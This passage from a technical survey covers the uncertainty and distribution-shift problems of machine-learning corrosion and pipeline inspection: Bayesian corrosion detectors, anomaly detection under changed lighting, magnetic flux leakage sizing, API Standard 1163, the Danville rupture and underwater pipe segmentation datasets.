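Yin and colleagues also tested how hard the rating is for people. Two people without a background in materials science had several training sessions with a corrosion expert, then rated 60 panels together. They measured the width of the corrosion at up to 12 points on each panel and had five minutes per panel. They came within one class of the expert rating on 75% of panels and matched it exactly on 38%. Guessing among the five classes would match 20%, and the best neural networks reached 83%. A photograph of a rusty girder is presumably harder to rate than these flat laboratory panels.

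Experienced inspectors disagree too. *dacl10k* (2023), the paper that introduced the bridge dataset of that name, cites an American trial in which 49 inspectors rated seven structures. About 56% of their condition ratings differed significantly from the reference rating, although those ratings cover all kinds of damage. In *Viability of bridge inspectors determining defect ratings using photographic images* (Nepomuceno, Vardanega and colleagues, 2023), ten people in the British bridge sector rated defects from photographs. Corrosion was the most common defect in the original site inspections. On a five-point scale, the average severity was 2.55 from photographs and 2.19 on site. Agreement was closer for severe defects, but each bridge had only one remote rater, so the differences could come from the photographs, the rater or both.

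Using AI models as raters doesn't remove disagreement about how severe rust is. In a small test by the company StatSoft, *The Subjectivity of Severity*, one data scientist and three AI models rated the rust in 291 images. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.40 to 0.77.

Imperfect labels may do less harm than one would expect, though. *Segmentation Dataset for Reinforced Concrete Construction* (2024), with 14,805 images for robotic inspection, found that inconsistent labels had a negligible effect on its models, while more data helped. Missed defects were the main kind of error. In their 2018 study, Nash and colleagues trained one model on 250 images labelled by undergraduates and another on 10 images labelled by experts. On three test images, the published pixel counts give a mean IoU for corrosion of 0.39 for the large set and 0.29 for the small one. (The paper also gives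 F-scores of 0.55 and 0.23, but its own pixel counts imply about 0.44 for the small set.)

Small labelling errors, such as roughly drawn edges around corrosion, tend to average out over many images. But if every labeller overlooks the same form of corrosion, or nobody photographs it, adding more images of the usual kind won't correct the omission.

### Three Bayesian corrosion detectors

An ordinary network has one value for each of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. With a few hundred photographs, many different sets of weights would fit the data about equally well. They should give similar answers on familiar images, but they may differ elsewhere. Bayesian deep learning uses this. It treats the weights w as uncertain, with a probability distribution p(w | D) given the training data D, and averages the predictions over it:

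p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ (1/T) Σₜ p(y | x, wₜ)

Engineers cannot compute the integral exactly for a large network, so they approximate it by running the image through the network once with each of T sets of weights. The average of these T passes is the prediction, and the spread between them measures what the model has not learned.

In 2022, Nash and colleagues built three versions of a corrosion detector that obtain the T sets of weights in different ways:

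- The variational version replaces some weights with bell curves. Training sets the centre and width of each curve, and every pass draws new values from them.
- Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of the network. Dropout is common during training, where it discourages the network from relying on any single feature. Here it stays on in use, so each pass runs a slightly different network.
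- The ensemble consists of separately trained networks. It had nine members and, unlike the other two, always gives the same output for the same image.

The training data were 225 photographs from one industrial site, in which experts had labelled each pixel as corrosion or background. All versions started from a network already trained to segment "stuff" in everyday photographs. The group used tenfold cross-validation, training ten times and holding back a different tenth of the images each time.

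The spread between passes estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's ignorance and should shrink with more training data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image itself, for example when a plate lies in deep shadow. Valiuddin, van Sloun and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Probabilistic Image Segmentation*, describe the two as model ignorance and data ambiguity. To estimate the aleatoric part, Nash and colleagues gave the network a second output, s, for every pixel. They adapted a training loss whose usual form is

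½ e⁻ˢ · ℓ + ½ s,

where ℓ is the ordinary penalty for a wrong prediction. A large s reduces the penalty but adds a cost of its own. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s = ln ℓ, so the network does best by reporting a high s where it expects to be wrong and a low s elsewhere. It needs no labels for uncertainty to learn this.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar images

All three versions had an average F1 above 0.71 in cross-validation, and the ensemble was the most accurate. An earlier model from the same group had reached 0.55 on a subset of the data. The best published result for corrosion at the time was 0.71, but it came from a different private dataset, so the comparison is loose. The held-back photographs also came from the same site as the training photographs.

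For a harder test, the group labelled 14 images from quite different settings, including a corroded bridge column, exhaust vents and a person inspecting a bridge in front of foliage. All three versions marked foliage, water, and text on signs or in the camera's timestamp as corrosion. They also made false detections where the lighting differed markedly from that in the training set.

The maximum epistemic uncertainty in an image was generally higher for these 14 images than for the familiar ones, so Nash and colleagues suggest using it as a rough confidence level for the whole image. It could work as a runtime monitor, but they did not report how many false and missed alarms a given threshold would produce, and 14 images would be too few to set one.

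The epistemic uncertainty maps differed a lot in quality. The ensemble's maps kept fine detail, the dropout maps had bands across them, and the variational maps were concentrated at the edges of detected corrosion. The aleatoric maps were similar for all three methods, with high values in shadows, overexposed areas and dark paint. An inspector could use these maps to decide where to take another photograph.

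The group also tried to correct the predictions automatically by subtracting the standard deviation across passes from the average. If the passes average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the adjusted value is 0.70, below the study's detection threshold of 0.75, so the pixel changes from corrosion to background. On familiar images, this raised the best achievable F1 for dropout and the ensemble but lowered it for the variational version. On the unfamiliar images, it lowered the best F1 for all three. Predictions probably varied between passes for real rust in strange surroundings as well as for leaves, so the subtraction removed both. On this evidence, epistemic uncertainty is better used to send an image to a person than to overrule the detector. It can also help engineers choose which images to label next.

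### Splitting the entropy

Many later studies measure the spread with entropy instead of the standard deviation. For a pixel with probability p of being corroded, the entropy is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and has its maximum, ln 2 = 0.693, at p = 0.5. If p̄ is the average over T passes, then

H(p̄) = (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ) + I.

The left side is the predictive entropy, or total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual passes, which researchers usually read as aleatoric uncertainty. The term I is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of weights. It measures how much the passes disagree, so researchers usually read it as epistemic uncertainty.

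Suppose that two passes give a pixel probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the predictive entropy is 0.693. Each pass gives a fairly confident prediction, with an entropy of 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both passes give 0.5, the mean and the predictive entropy are the same, but the average entropy is also 0.693 and the mutual information is zero. A single confidence figure of 50% would not show this difference. Labelled examples of similar surfaces should help when the passes give different probabilities, while a better photograph is more likely to help when both give 0.5.

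Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate in practice. Nash and colleagues point out that the aleatoric estimate should ideally depend only on the image, but in Bayesian deep learning it also depends on the model. A network may also output 0.5 in every pass because its training data included no surface like the one in the image, and the formula would count that uncertainty as aleatoric.

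The choice of method also affects the result. *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025) compared dropout with an ensemble on medical images. Dropout gave a mean predictive entropy of 0.009 and a mean mutual information of 0.002, so disagreement made up roughly a fifth of the total. The ensemble gave 0.021 and 0.013, or about three fifths. The averages are low because most pixels in a scan are easy to classify. Both measures rose on unfamiliar inputs, where accuracy fell.

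*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports that dropout tends to mark large regions as somewhat uncertain instead of locating the errors, and that the quality of its uncertainty estimates depends on where engineers place the dropout layers. Running more than 20 to 30 passes added little. Ensembles are usually better calibrated, but each added member requires more training compute. *Uncertainty quantification for deep learning in ultrasonic crack characterization*, which is closer to industrial inspection, used both methods to estimate the size of cracks in pipes from ultrasound images. It also checked whether the uncertainty was high for defects outside the training data. The ensemble did better than dropout.

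### When every pass agrees and is wrong

Suppose corrosion has blistered a grey coating, and the training set contains no blisters. All its smooth grey surfaces are labelled "sound". Nine networks trained on these photographs could each give the blister a 2% probability of being corroded. The predictive entropy is then 0.098 and the mutual information is zero. Because the corrosion probability and both uncertainty measures are low, the pixel appears sound and easy to classify, and the monitor raises no alarm.

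Extra passes don't solve this, because their errors are not independent. In the 2022 detector, the passes share the same photographs, labels, network design and earlier training on everyday scenes. If all of these lead the networks to classify grey surfaces as sound, the networks are likely to agree even when a grey surface is corroded. They can also agree on a false detection, for example if all nine classify an orange sponge as rust.

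How often this happens with a new form of corrosion is unknown. The 14 unfamiliar images in the 2022 study differed from the training data in setting, and in most of the errors that Nash and colleagues describe on them, the detector mistook leaves, water or text for corrosion. A direct test would leave one form of corrosion out of training, then count how many examples of it the detector misses and how many of those misses come with high uncertainty. The marine collection with eight types looks suitable, since engineers could train a detector on seven and test it on the eighth.

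More recent work on corrosion has concentrated on accuracy and stability. In a master's thesis at the University of Waikato, *Corrosion Segmentation on Steel Structures via Illumination-Aware Preprocessing and Bayesian U²-Net*, Zheng (2025) added variational (Bayesian) layers to the segmentation network U²-Net. Software first evens out the lighting in each image. Over 45 training runs, the network averaged an F1 of 75.1%, an IoU of 60.4% and a recall of 71.5%, and its results varied less between runs than those of the two networks without these layers. It also runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that a robot could carry.

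These figures imply a precision of about 79%, and the network still misses more than a quarter of the corroded pixels. The figures come from Zheng's own dataset, so they can't show whether the network is better than the 2022 detectors. They also don't show whether its uncertainty rises on a form of corrosion it was not trained on. Zheng leaves classifying corrosion types, and using other sensors for them, to future work.

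### Learning what sound surfaces look like

Another approach is to train an anomaly detector only on images of undamaged surfaces, so that it flags whatever differs from them. In principle, it can find a form of corrosion that nobody has photographed, provided the corrosion visibly changes the surface.

PatchCore, a widely used method, applies the nearest-neighbour distance that can identify OOD images to small patches of an image. It stores a representative selection of sound patches, as features from a neural network, in a memory bank. A new image's score is the largest distance from any of its patches to the nearest patch in the bank:

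s = maxₚ minₖ ‖zₚ − mₖ‖,

where zₚ is the p-th patch of the new image and mₖ is the k-th stored patch. One strange patch is enough for a high score, which is useful when a pit covers only a small part of a plate.

The formula gives a high score to any patch far from the bank, whatever the reason. Suppose sound plates usually score about 1, a pitted plate scores 3 and the alarm threshold is 2. If the sun is lower on the next flight, a weld on a sound plate may cast a long shadow that appears in none of the stored images, which raises the plate's score to 3.5 and sets off the alarm. The pitted plate may lie in the shade, where the pits have less contrast, and score only 2.8, less than the sound plate.

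Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, measured how much such changes matter. They used two collections of factory-product images, MVTec and RealIAD, and altered the test images by software at the highest of five severity levels. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so 50% is no better than guessing. RoDA is their own method, which adapts PatchCore to the changed images:

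| Test images | PatchCore, MVTec | RoDA, MVTec | PatchCore, RealIAD | RoDA, RealIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.81 | 98.81 | 90.35 | 90.35 |
| Noise | 80.23 | 87.92 | 60.27 | 72.48 |
| Blur | 91.22 | 96.56 | 76.75 | 80.11 |
| Brightness | 91.91 | 96.44 | 62.60 | 71.17 |
| Contrast | 60.89 | 84.45 | 49.65 | 60.22 |

When contrast is altered, PatchCore does little better than guessing on MVTec and no better than guessing on RealIAD. Liao and colleagues explain that a shift raises the anomaly scores overall, but by different amounts in different patches. Another detector they tested tended to mark the whole object or background as defective when brightness or contrast changed.

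AUROC understates the problem for a robot with a fixed alarm threshold. If a lighting change added 2 to every score, the images would stay in the same order, so the AUROC would not change, but every sound plate in the example above would score 3 and set off the alarm. An operator would have to set a new threshold for each kind of lighting, or keep the lighting constant with lamps on the robot.

RoDA adapts using an unlabelled fifth of the altered images, and Liao and colleagues test it on the rest. It shifts the network's features so that the new patches lie closer to the memory bank, but this can also pull defects closer. In one comparison, the basic matching step paired 176 of 376 defective patches with sound ones in the bank, and adding rotated and otherwise varied copies of the new images cut this to 61. An operator who adapted such a detector on images of a badly corroded hull might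 therefore train it to treat corrosion as normal.

Training on varied lighting is an alternative if engineers can predict the variation. A method called GNL scored 86.50 on MVTec with altered contrast, slightly better than RoDA, because GNL's training included automatic contrast changes. It did worse than RoDA under noise, blur and brightness changes.

*NFAD* (2026) filters out variation that it attributes to nuisances such as lighting. On VisA, another set of product images, its AUROC was 98.8 on unaltered images with or without the filter. Under a moderate contrast change, the filter raised AUROC from 85.1 to 91.0. It also helped with blur and noise, which were not used to build the filter.

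None of these tests used corroded structures. A factory can photograph each product from the same angle, but a drone passes old paint, welds, repairs and bird droppings, all of which may be harmless and missing from the memory bank. When *NFAD* applied its filter to PatchCore, a moderate setting raised the image score by 1.5 points, but stronger settings made the method worse at locating the defect within the image. Filtering could do more harm with early rust, because a slight change of colour may be its only visible sign, and a filter for lighting could remove that change.

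## Magnetic inspection of pipes: defects outside a tool's specification

Most long-distance pipelines are buried, and a camera inside one can't see corrosion on the outer surface, so operators send a tool through the pipe to measure the wall magnetically. A model that interprets the tool's signals has much the same weakness as a visual corrosion detector. It learns from a limited set of pipes and defects, and the next pipe may have defects outside that set.

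### How the tool reads the wall

Magnetic flux leakage (MFL) tools use strong magnets to magnetise the steel of the pipe wall until it can carry little more magnetic flux. Nearly all the flux stays inside the wall where it has its full thickness, but where corrosion has removed metal, the remaining steel can't carry all the flux, so some leaks out and re-enters beyond the defect. Sensors close to the wall record this leakage as the tool moves. MFL can detect metal loss on either side of the wall because the magnets act on its whole thickness.

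The sensors measure the field in three directions. Software often turns the readings into a coloured image, with distance along the pipe on one axis and the angle around it on the other. Each image in the dataset released with *PipeMFL-240K* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers the full circumference of 5 metres of pipe. Metal loss usually appears as a small yellow spot or stripe, or as a blue-red-blue spindle. A weld joining two lengths of pipe appears as a straight line from top to bottom.

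A model then has to infer the defect from the signal. *Evolution Mechanism and High-Precision Quantitative Identification of MFL Signals from Defects* describes a two-stage design. One network combines the signals from the three axes and classifies the defect, and a group of seven networks then estimates the sizes of the different defects. A classification mistake can therefore cause an error in the size estimate.

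*Research on the Forward Solving Method of Defect Leakage Signal* lists several factors besides defect size that affect the signal: the angle of the sensor, the strength of the magnetisation, the properties of the steel and the speed of the tool. The same signal can therefore come from a 3 mm pit in one pipe and a 4 mm pit in another, which is concept shift.

### Lift-off

Lift-off is the gap between the sensor and the metal. A simple physical model shows why it matters. The model treats the two edges of a long groove as lines of opposite magnetic charge. Above the middle of the groove, the leakage field along the pipe is proportional to

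q · b / (b² + h²),

where q is the strength of the charge, which increases with the groove's depth, b is half the groove's width and h is the lift-off.

For a groove 10 mm wide, b is 5 mm. Raising the sensor from 1 mm to 3 mm changes b/(b² + h²) from 5/26 to 5/34, which weakens the signal by 24%. For a groove 2 mm wide, the value falls from 1/2 to 1/10, a loss of 80%. If the software assumes a lift-off of 1 mm and takes depth to be proportional to the signal, then at 3 mm it would report a 4 mm deep groove as 3.1 mm deep if the groove is wide, and 0.8 mm deep if it is narrow. A larger lift-off also broadens the signal, so a model might be able to correct the error if its training data include such lift-offs.

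Corrosion makes this worse because a rough surface shakes the sensor, which changes the lift-off just where the tool needs to measure the wall. A model trained on grooves machined into smooth steel would have no examples of this.

Lift-off also affects eddy-current sensors, which some robots use on boiler walls and other metal surfaces. An alternating current in a coil induces loops of current in the nearby metal, and these loops alter the coil's electrical behaviour. A crack or pit disturbs the loops. Sensors for fine surface corrosion typically need to stay about 1 mm from the metal.

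Laboratory results on lift-off are mixed. Engineers developing a robot for power-plant boilers placed a coil array over cracked steel at distances from 0 to 5 mm in 0.1 mm steps and from 6 to 50 mm in 1 mm steps. The array detected all the narrow cracks, and its signal, a shift in the coil's resonance frequency, weakened only slightly as the gap grew.

Fine corrosion is harder to inspect because the pits may be only 0.05 mm deep. Another team used a robot arm to scan steel plates (one flat, four concave and four convex) that had spent seven days in salt spray. In a scan of the flat plate, the positions of four reference marks were off by about 0.5 mm (root mean square), half the usual lift-off, although part of the error may have been sideways. Errors in the arm's path also produced a gradual trend in the signal, which can overlap with the signs of corrosion. The eddy-current patterns still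 closely matched depths measured under a microscope, but the team warned that software may miss defects if the positioning errors are too large for it to correct.

Tilt has a similar effect, because it gives each coil in a rigid array a different lift-off. If a 50 mm long array tilts by one degree, one end is about 0.9 mm farther from the surface than the other. Software can correct for a constant gap or tilt more easily than one that changes between readings, as happens over heavy rust.

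### Detecting damage in familiar pipelines

Qu and colleagues collected 240,320 MFL images from 11 pipelines in service, about 1,480 km in total. Six analysts marked 191,530 objects in 12 classes. Four are types of damage, and the other eight are components such as valves and bends, which help engineers locate the damage along the pipe.

The best overall score was a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.498, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a box counting as correct if its IoU was at least 50%. Two detectors reached it. These are some of the class scores for one of them, a large model from the YOLO family:

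| Class | Objects in the test set | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Metal loss | 29,720 | 0.216 |
| Corrosion cluster | 573 | 0.103 |
| Anomaly in a weld between pipe lengths | 4,135 | 0.048 |
| Anomaly in a spiral weld | 3,423 | 0.073 |
| Valve | 23 | 0.878 |
| Repair sleeve | 58 | 0.878 |
| Flange | 4 | 0.750 |

The mean is 0.11 for the four damage classes and 0.69 for the eight component classes. The overall score gives every class equal weight, so four flanges count as much as nearly 30,000 areas of metal loss. With all classes pooled, the model found 28% of the objects, and half of its boxes were correct.

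The small size of the damaged areas is probably one reason for the low damage scores. The detectors work on square sections 2,400 pixels wide, shrunk to 640. One area of metal loss in the dataset is 35 by 89 pixels, which shrinks to about 9 by 24. Small bars in the bridge photographs had the same problem. Damage signals are also faint, and several damage classes look alike.

The labels appear to be good. More than 5,000 excavation reports confirmed over 98% of the annotations they covered. But this figure measures only precision. Operators seldom dig where the analysts have marked nothing, so it can't show how much damage the analysts missed.

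### Moving to another pipeline

Huang, Du and Yuan (2026) point out in *Toward Image–Magnetic Flux Leakage Dual-Modality Inspection of Steel Pipes* that these scores come from a main test on pipelines that also appear in the training data, while a separate set covers an unseen pipeline. The separate set is the relevant one for an operator with a newly inspected line.

The 11 pipelines differ enough for this to matter. Their diameters range from 457 to 813 mm and their ages from 1 to 20 years. One has ten times as many marked objects per metre as another. Anomalies in the welds between pipe lengths make up 27% of the objects in one pipeline and 0.3% in another, which is a large label shift. One pipeline has no corrosion clusters, and another has nearly half of the total. If engineers held back the second of these for testing, they would remove all its clusters from the training data.

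The amount of training data also matters. Huang and colleagues note that one medium-sized detector's mAP fell from 0.450 to 0.169 when it had only a sixteenth of the training data. A company with records from one or two pipelines may get results closer to the lower figure.

The decision to dig depends on a defect's size, but there is less evidence on sizing defects than on detecting them. Huang and colleagues reviewed 126 works, 43 of them on MFL and other electromagnetic methods, and found that most sizing results came from simulations or laboratory measurements. One method measured the depth of long, narrow cracks to within 0.7 mm in physical experiments. Few studies compared their estimates with excavated pipe or with ultrasonic measurements. Huang and colleagues also warn that older methods, which rely on hand-chosen signal features, transfer poorly between pipe diameters, magnetisation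 levels and lift-offs.

Engineers can adapt a trained model with a few examples from a new pipeline, an approach called transfer learning. But no published study seems to report a learned model's sizing error on a new pipeline both before and after adaptation. Such a study would need measured depths from the new pipeline, most of which would have to come from excavations. Without one, a low error on simulated pits is weak evidence that a model will size defects accurately on a new pipeline.

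### API Standard 1163

The pipeline industry already has a way to state where a tool's performance figures apply. The American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry body, publishes Standard 1163, *In-line Inspection Systems Qualification* (third edition, 2021). It covers the whole inspection system, including the tool, procedures, staff and software.

Under the standard, the inspection company makes verifiable statements about performance, including the probability of detecting a defect, the probability of identifying it correctly and the accuracy of its measured size. These figures depend on the type of defect. The standard's example template treats metal loss, dents and cracks separately and has an entry for performance in 90-degree bends. The Pipeline Operators Forum's *Specifications and requirements for in-line inspection of pipelines* (2016) also has a heading for exclusions and limitations.

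The figures also depend on "essential variables", the term pipeline engineers use for characteristics that can change a system's performance, such as tool speed or wall thickness. *API STD 1163*, a summary from the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, explains that companies must provide objective evidence that a tool can detect and size defects under specific operating conditions. Tests may include pulling the tool through pipe with known defects. The operator then has to choose a tool suited to the expected defects, keep the run within the specified limits and confirm the results.

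This resembles an operational design domain, since it ties a performance claim to a written list of conditions. A tool qualified for metal loss up to a certain speed has no stated performance for cracks, or for metal loss at a higher speed. The list of defect types is especially useful for a learned model, which may have no suitable class for defects that aren't on it. Because the standard covers analysis software, an operator could reasonably ask for new evidence after a company retrains its sizing model.

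A specification can still overstate a tool's accuracy. A common one for metal loss gives depth to within ±10%, normally of the wall thickness, with 80% certainty. If a tool reports a depth of 50%, the true depth should then be between 40% and 60% about four times out of five. *API 1163 3rd Edition*, a blog post by the software company Irth, claims that only one of 21 inspection providers met this specification.

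The standard is voluntary unless a regulator adopts it. *The Third Edition of API Standard 1163, In-line Inspection Systems Qualification* (Cuervo and McQueen, 2022) explains that US regulators added in-line inspection sections to the federal pipeline rules in 2017 and 2020, and adopted the standard's 2013 second edition.

### The Danville rupture

At 1:23 a.m. on 1 August 2019, a natural gas pipeline 30 inches (76 cm) in diameter ruptured near Danville, Kentucky, and the gas caught fire. One person died and six were injured. The fire destroyed five homes and damaged 14 others, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Enbridge Inc. Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2022).

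Analysts interpreted the Danville inspection data, and the report mentions no learned model, so the accident does not appear to have been a failure of machine learning. It is relevant here only because it shows the harm an unrecognised defect can cause.

The pipe broke at a hard spot, a patch of steel that had cooled too quickly during manufacture in 1957. A hard spot can crack more easily than ordinary steel, but it can occur without any metal loss. Magnetic tools passed through this section in 2003, 2010, 2011 and 2018. Only the 2011 tool was designed to find hard spots, and the others had little or no ability to detect manufacturing defects.

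The 2011 tool magnetised the wall twice, first with a strong field and then with a weaker one. A hard spot is more difficult to magnetise than the steel around it, so it disturbs a weak field. A strong field nearly saturates both, and the difference disappears. Metal loss produces a signal in both fields, so analysts looked for signals that appeared only in the weaker one. A runtime monitor that checked only the strong-field data for unfamiliar signals would probably have missed the hard spot, which would leave almost no trace there.

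The inspection company reported 16 hard spots in 2011. After the accident, its successor analysed the same data again at the NTSB's request:

| | 2011 analysis | 2019 re-analysis | NTSB laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard spots in the inspected section | 16 | 441 | not measured |
| Hard spots where the rupture began | none (nearest about 2.2 miles away) | 2 | 1 |
| Hardness there, on the Brinell scale | not reported | 241 and 245 | 362 to 381 |

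The successor company attributed the increase to better computer hardware and software. According to the NTSB, results from such tools also depend heavily on the analyst, including the analyst's choice of settings such as signal gain.

The re-analysis was not accurate either. It divided one hard spot into two, greatly underestimated its hardness and predicted another hard spot where the laboratory found none. Ordinary steel in this pipeline has a hardness of about 180 to 200 Brinell, and current standards reject a hard spot of this size at 327 or more. In 2019 the pipeline's owner, Enbridge, required excavation only above 300. So even if Enbridge had received the new results before the accident, the predicted hardness alone would not have required it to dig there.

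The tool's specification did not make clear whether its figures for detection, location and sizing applied to hard spots, metal loss or both. To be consistent with the 2005 edition of API 1163, which was already industry best practice, it should also have given upper and lower detection limits for hard spots.

The previous owner, Spectra, checked the 2011 results by digging up four of the reported hard spots. The measurements agreed well with the tool's predictions, and Spectra then considered the threat eliminated on this section. But because all four digs were at places the analysts had flagged, they could reveal a false detection or a wrong hardness but not an unreported hard spot. Even after the accident, investigators could compare predictions with measurements at only seven places, too few to judge the accuracy of the tool or of either analysis.

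The conditions around the pipe also changed after the inspection. In 2014 Spectra reversed the direction of the gas, and from 2017 compressors raised the temperature south of Danville by about 30°F (17°C), and heat softens the pipe's coal-tar coating. As corrosion increased, technicians raised the voltage of the electrical system that protects the steel. That system also produces hydrogen wherever the coating is damaged. Hydrogen entered the hard spot and cracked it. The hard spot had been there since 1957, but these changes made it more dangerous, so its risk would have needed reassessing even if the 2011 list had been correct. Neither Spectra nor Enbridge reassessed the hard spots after the reversal.

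The same inspection company had run its hard-spot tool on at least 1,320 miles of pipeline. The NTSB concluded that operators may not know the location, size or hardness of hard spots on lines inspected with such tools before 2013. Enbridge has since run newer tools on several sections and excavated more than 120 sites to check them. While it addressed this and other gaps in its data, it lowered the pressure on 28% of the length of its gas network.

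## Underwater images in water the model has not seen

Operators also inspect pipelines from the outside. On the seabed, they send an underwater vehicle along the pipe with cameras, sonar or both. The water between the camera and the pipe changes every picture, and how much depends on the place, the distance and the recent weather. A detector trained on one survey may therefore receive quite different pictures on the next.

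### How water changes an image

Water absorbs red light over a much shorter distance than green or blue, so rust loses the colour that would help to identify it on land. Particles such as silt scatter some daylight or lamplight into the lens before it reaches the pipe. This backscatter covers the picture with a pale haze and, as *Osmosis* (2024) explains, increases with distance whatever the scene contains. Other particles deflect light from the pipe by a small angle, which blurs the pipe's edges.

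*Single-Step Latent Diffusion for Underwater Image Restoration* (2025) gives a widely used equation for the first two effects. For each colour channel,

I = J · exp(−az) + B · (1 − exp(−bz)),

where I is the brightness that the camera records, J is the brightness it would record without any water, z is the distance to the object and B is the brightness of open water with nothing in view. The coefficient a sets how fast the object's own light fades, and b sets how fast the veil builds up.

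Suppose that a and b are both 1 per metre and B is 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A pale pipe has a true brightness of 0.6 and the dark sand beside it 0.2. At 1 metre, exp(−1) is 0.368, so the pipe appears as 0.6 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 0.632 = 0.537. Contrast here is the difference between pipe and sand divided by their sum:

| Distance | Pipe | Sand | Difference | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
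| 0 m | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.50 |
| 1 m | 0.537 | 0.390 | 0.147 | 0.16 |
| 2 m | 0.514 | 0.459 | 0.054 | 0.06 |
| 3 m | 0.505 | 0.485 | 0.020 | 0.02 |
| 5 m | 0.501 | 0.498 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

A typical image file has 256 brightness levels, which are about 0.004 apart. At 5 metres the pipe and the sand differ by less than one level, so they may get the same value, in which case no software can separate them. Distance and murkiness affect contrast only through their product. If a storm doubles both coefficients, a vehicle 2 metres above the pipe gets the contrast it used to get from 4 metres.

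The equation leaves out blur and assumes even natural light. Ismiroglou, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) note in *Sea-ing Through Scattered Rays* that below a certain depth the vehicle needs its own lamps, which increase backscatter and light the scene unevenly. They add that most software for generating synthetic underwater images also ignores blur, which matters most in very cloudy water.

### Two pipeline datasets

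Few companies publish pictures of their pipelines, for reasons of security and privacy. REMARO, an EU-funded training network, released eight marine datasets, according to CORDIS's *Reliable AI for Marine Robotics*. Two show real pipes that the Portuguese company OceanScan-MST filmed with a small AUV. *SubPipe* (Álvarez-Tuñón, Marnet and colleagues, 2024) describes the first. The second, MarinaPipe, appears in Marnet's doctoral thesis, *Vision-based classification for underwater safety critical applications* (2024).

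| | SubPipe | MarinaPipe |
|---|---|---|
| Site | about 1 km of pipeline near Porto, at depths of up to 18 m | pipes on the floor of a marina |
| Light | dark, with strong colour loss | shallow water with visible sun rays |
| What hides the pipe | sand | sediment and algae |
| Camera images | 647 labelled frames | 1,723 frames from seven videos, 199 of them with a pipe |

SegFormer, the better of two segmentation networks tested on SubPipe, reached an IoU of 66% for the pipe and 92% for the background. The pipe score is modest for a straight object with a simple shape. The test was also fairly easy, because the training frames (the first 60% of the labelled frames) and the test frames (the last 20%) came from the same survey.

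MarinaPipe was much harder. Marnet trained SegFormer on one video, used another to check progress during training and tested on the remaining five:

| Video | Pipe partly hidden | IoU, pipe | IoU, background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | yes | 0.335 | 0.989 |
| 2 | no | 0.000 | 0.921 |
| 3 | no | 0.000 | 0.994 |
| 4 | yes | 0.124 | 0.990 |
| 5 | yes | 0.231 | 0.984 |
| 6 | yes | 0.026 | 0.962 |
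| 7 (validation) | yes | 0.090 | 0.970 |

Oddly, the network failed completely on the two videos in which nothing covered the pipe. Marnet attributes this to training only on partly hidden pipes. Video 2 is better evidence than video 3 because it has 70 frames with a pipe, while video 3 has only two. But distribution shift can't be the whole explanation, because the score was low even on the training video, which has just 43 frames with a pipe. Averaging over the two classes would make these failures look less serious. On video 3, for example, the mean IoU is 0.497 even though the network found no pipe.

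The scores on the two datasets don't show which water is harder, because the amounts of training data differ. Marnet doesn't report how well a network trained on one dataset finds the pipe in the other. The nearest equivalent used a network called DeepLabV3, trained on simulated underwater scenes from the MIMIR dataset. Its IoU for the pipe was 0.849 on simulated images held back from training and 0.214 on real survey images. Randomly changing the colour, brightness and blur of the training images raised the score on real images to 0.531. With the same changes, training on a different simulated site, with thinner pipes and shallower water, gave only 0.356. The real images looked more like the first site, so choosing training scenes that resemble the survey apparently helps.

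Poor pictures also make it harder for a vehicle to work out where it is. Álvarez-Tuñón and colleagues tried two hand-written programs that estimate a camera's motion by following details from frame to frame. Both lost track on SubPipe, though one worked briefly while the clamps around the pipe were in view. A learned method, TartanVO, kept going but had a position error of 182 metres. Further training on one SubPipe sequence cut the error on the next to 66.5 metres, but the group concluded that the model had overfitted. The vehicle follows a nearly straight path over uniform sand, so a model can score well by repeating the usual motion and would probably go wrong on a survey with more turns.

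### Choosing which images to label

Labelling is slow, and thousands of frames of the same pipe on the same sand add little new information. Marnet therefore used the network's uncertainty to choose which frames a person should label, a method called active learning. The main test used 64,920 frames from private pipeline surveys, supplied through the Danish company EIVA. The labels covered the pipe, its joints, the anodes that protect it from corrosion, boulders and parts of the survey vehicle.

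Training began with a random 5% of the images. Marnet then used Monte Carlo dropout, as in one of the corrosion detectors, to calculate the mutual information for every pixel of each remaining image, and averaged these values to score the image. Images that scored more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean were added to the training set, and the network was trained again. In practice, people would have to label these images first, but in this experiment the labels already existed. Marnet excluded images that scored more than 1.5 standard deviations below the mean from later rounds.

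The network trained on images selected by uncertainty reached a given accuracy with 15.9% fewer labelled images than one trained on a random selection. When both networks had used 12.5% of the data, the mean IoU was 67.5% with selection by uncertainty and 61.4% with random selection. Most of the gain came from the rarest class, boulders and survey vehicle, whose IoU rose from 40.3% to 58.6%.

The 15.9% figure is rough because it comes from a single run and depends on one round in which the network trained on randomly selected images did unusually well, then got worse in the next. Marnet repeated the experiment with four different starting sets, but on a small collection of street scenes. With the same threshold, selecting images by uncertainty did better than random selection all four times. With a lower threshold, which admitted more images per round, random selection did better once.

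Averaging over the whole image can hide a small defect. Suppose that 1% of an image's pixels show a strange growth on the pipe and have a mutual information of 0.4, and the other pixels have 0.01. The image would score 0.014 and rank below a slightly blurred picture of plain sand with 0.02 everywhere. Nash and colleagues used the maximum instead of the average for their corrosion images, which would rank the strange growth first. Discarding the images with the lowest scores also risks losing unfamiliar defects that every pass classified as background, because nobody would ever label them.

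### Turbidity in a tank

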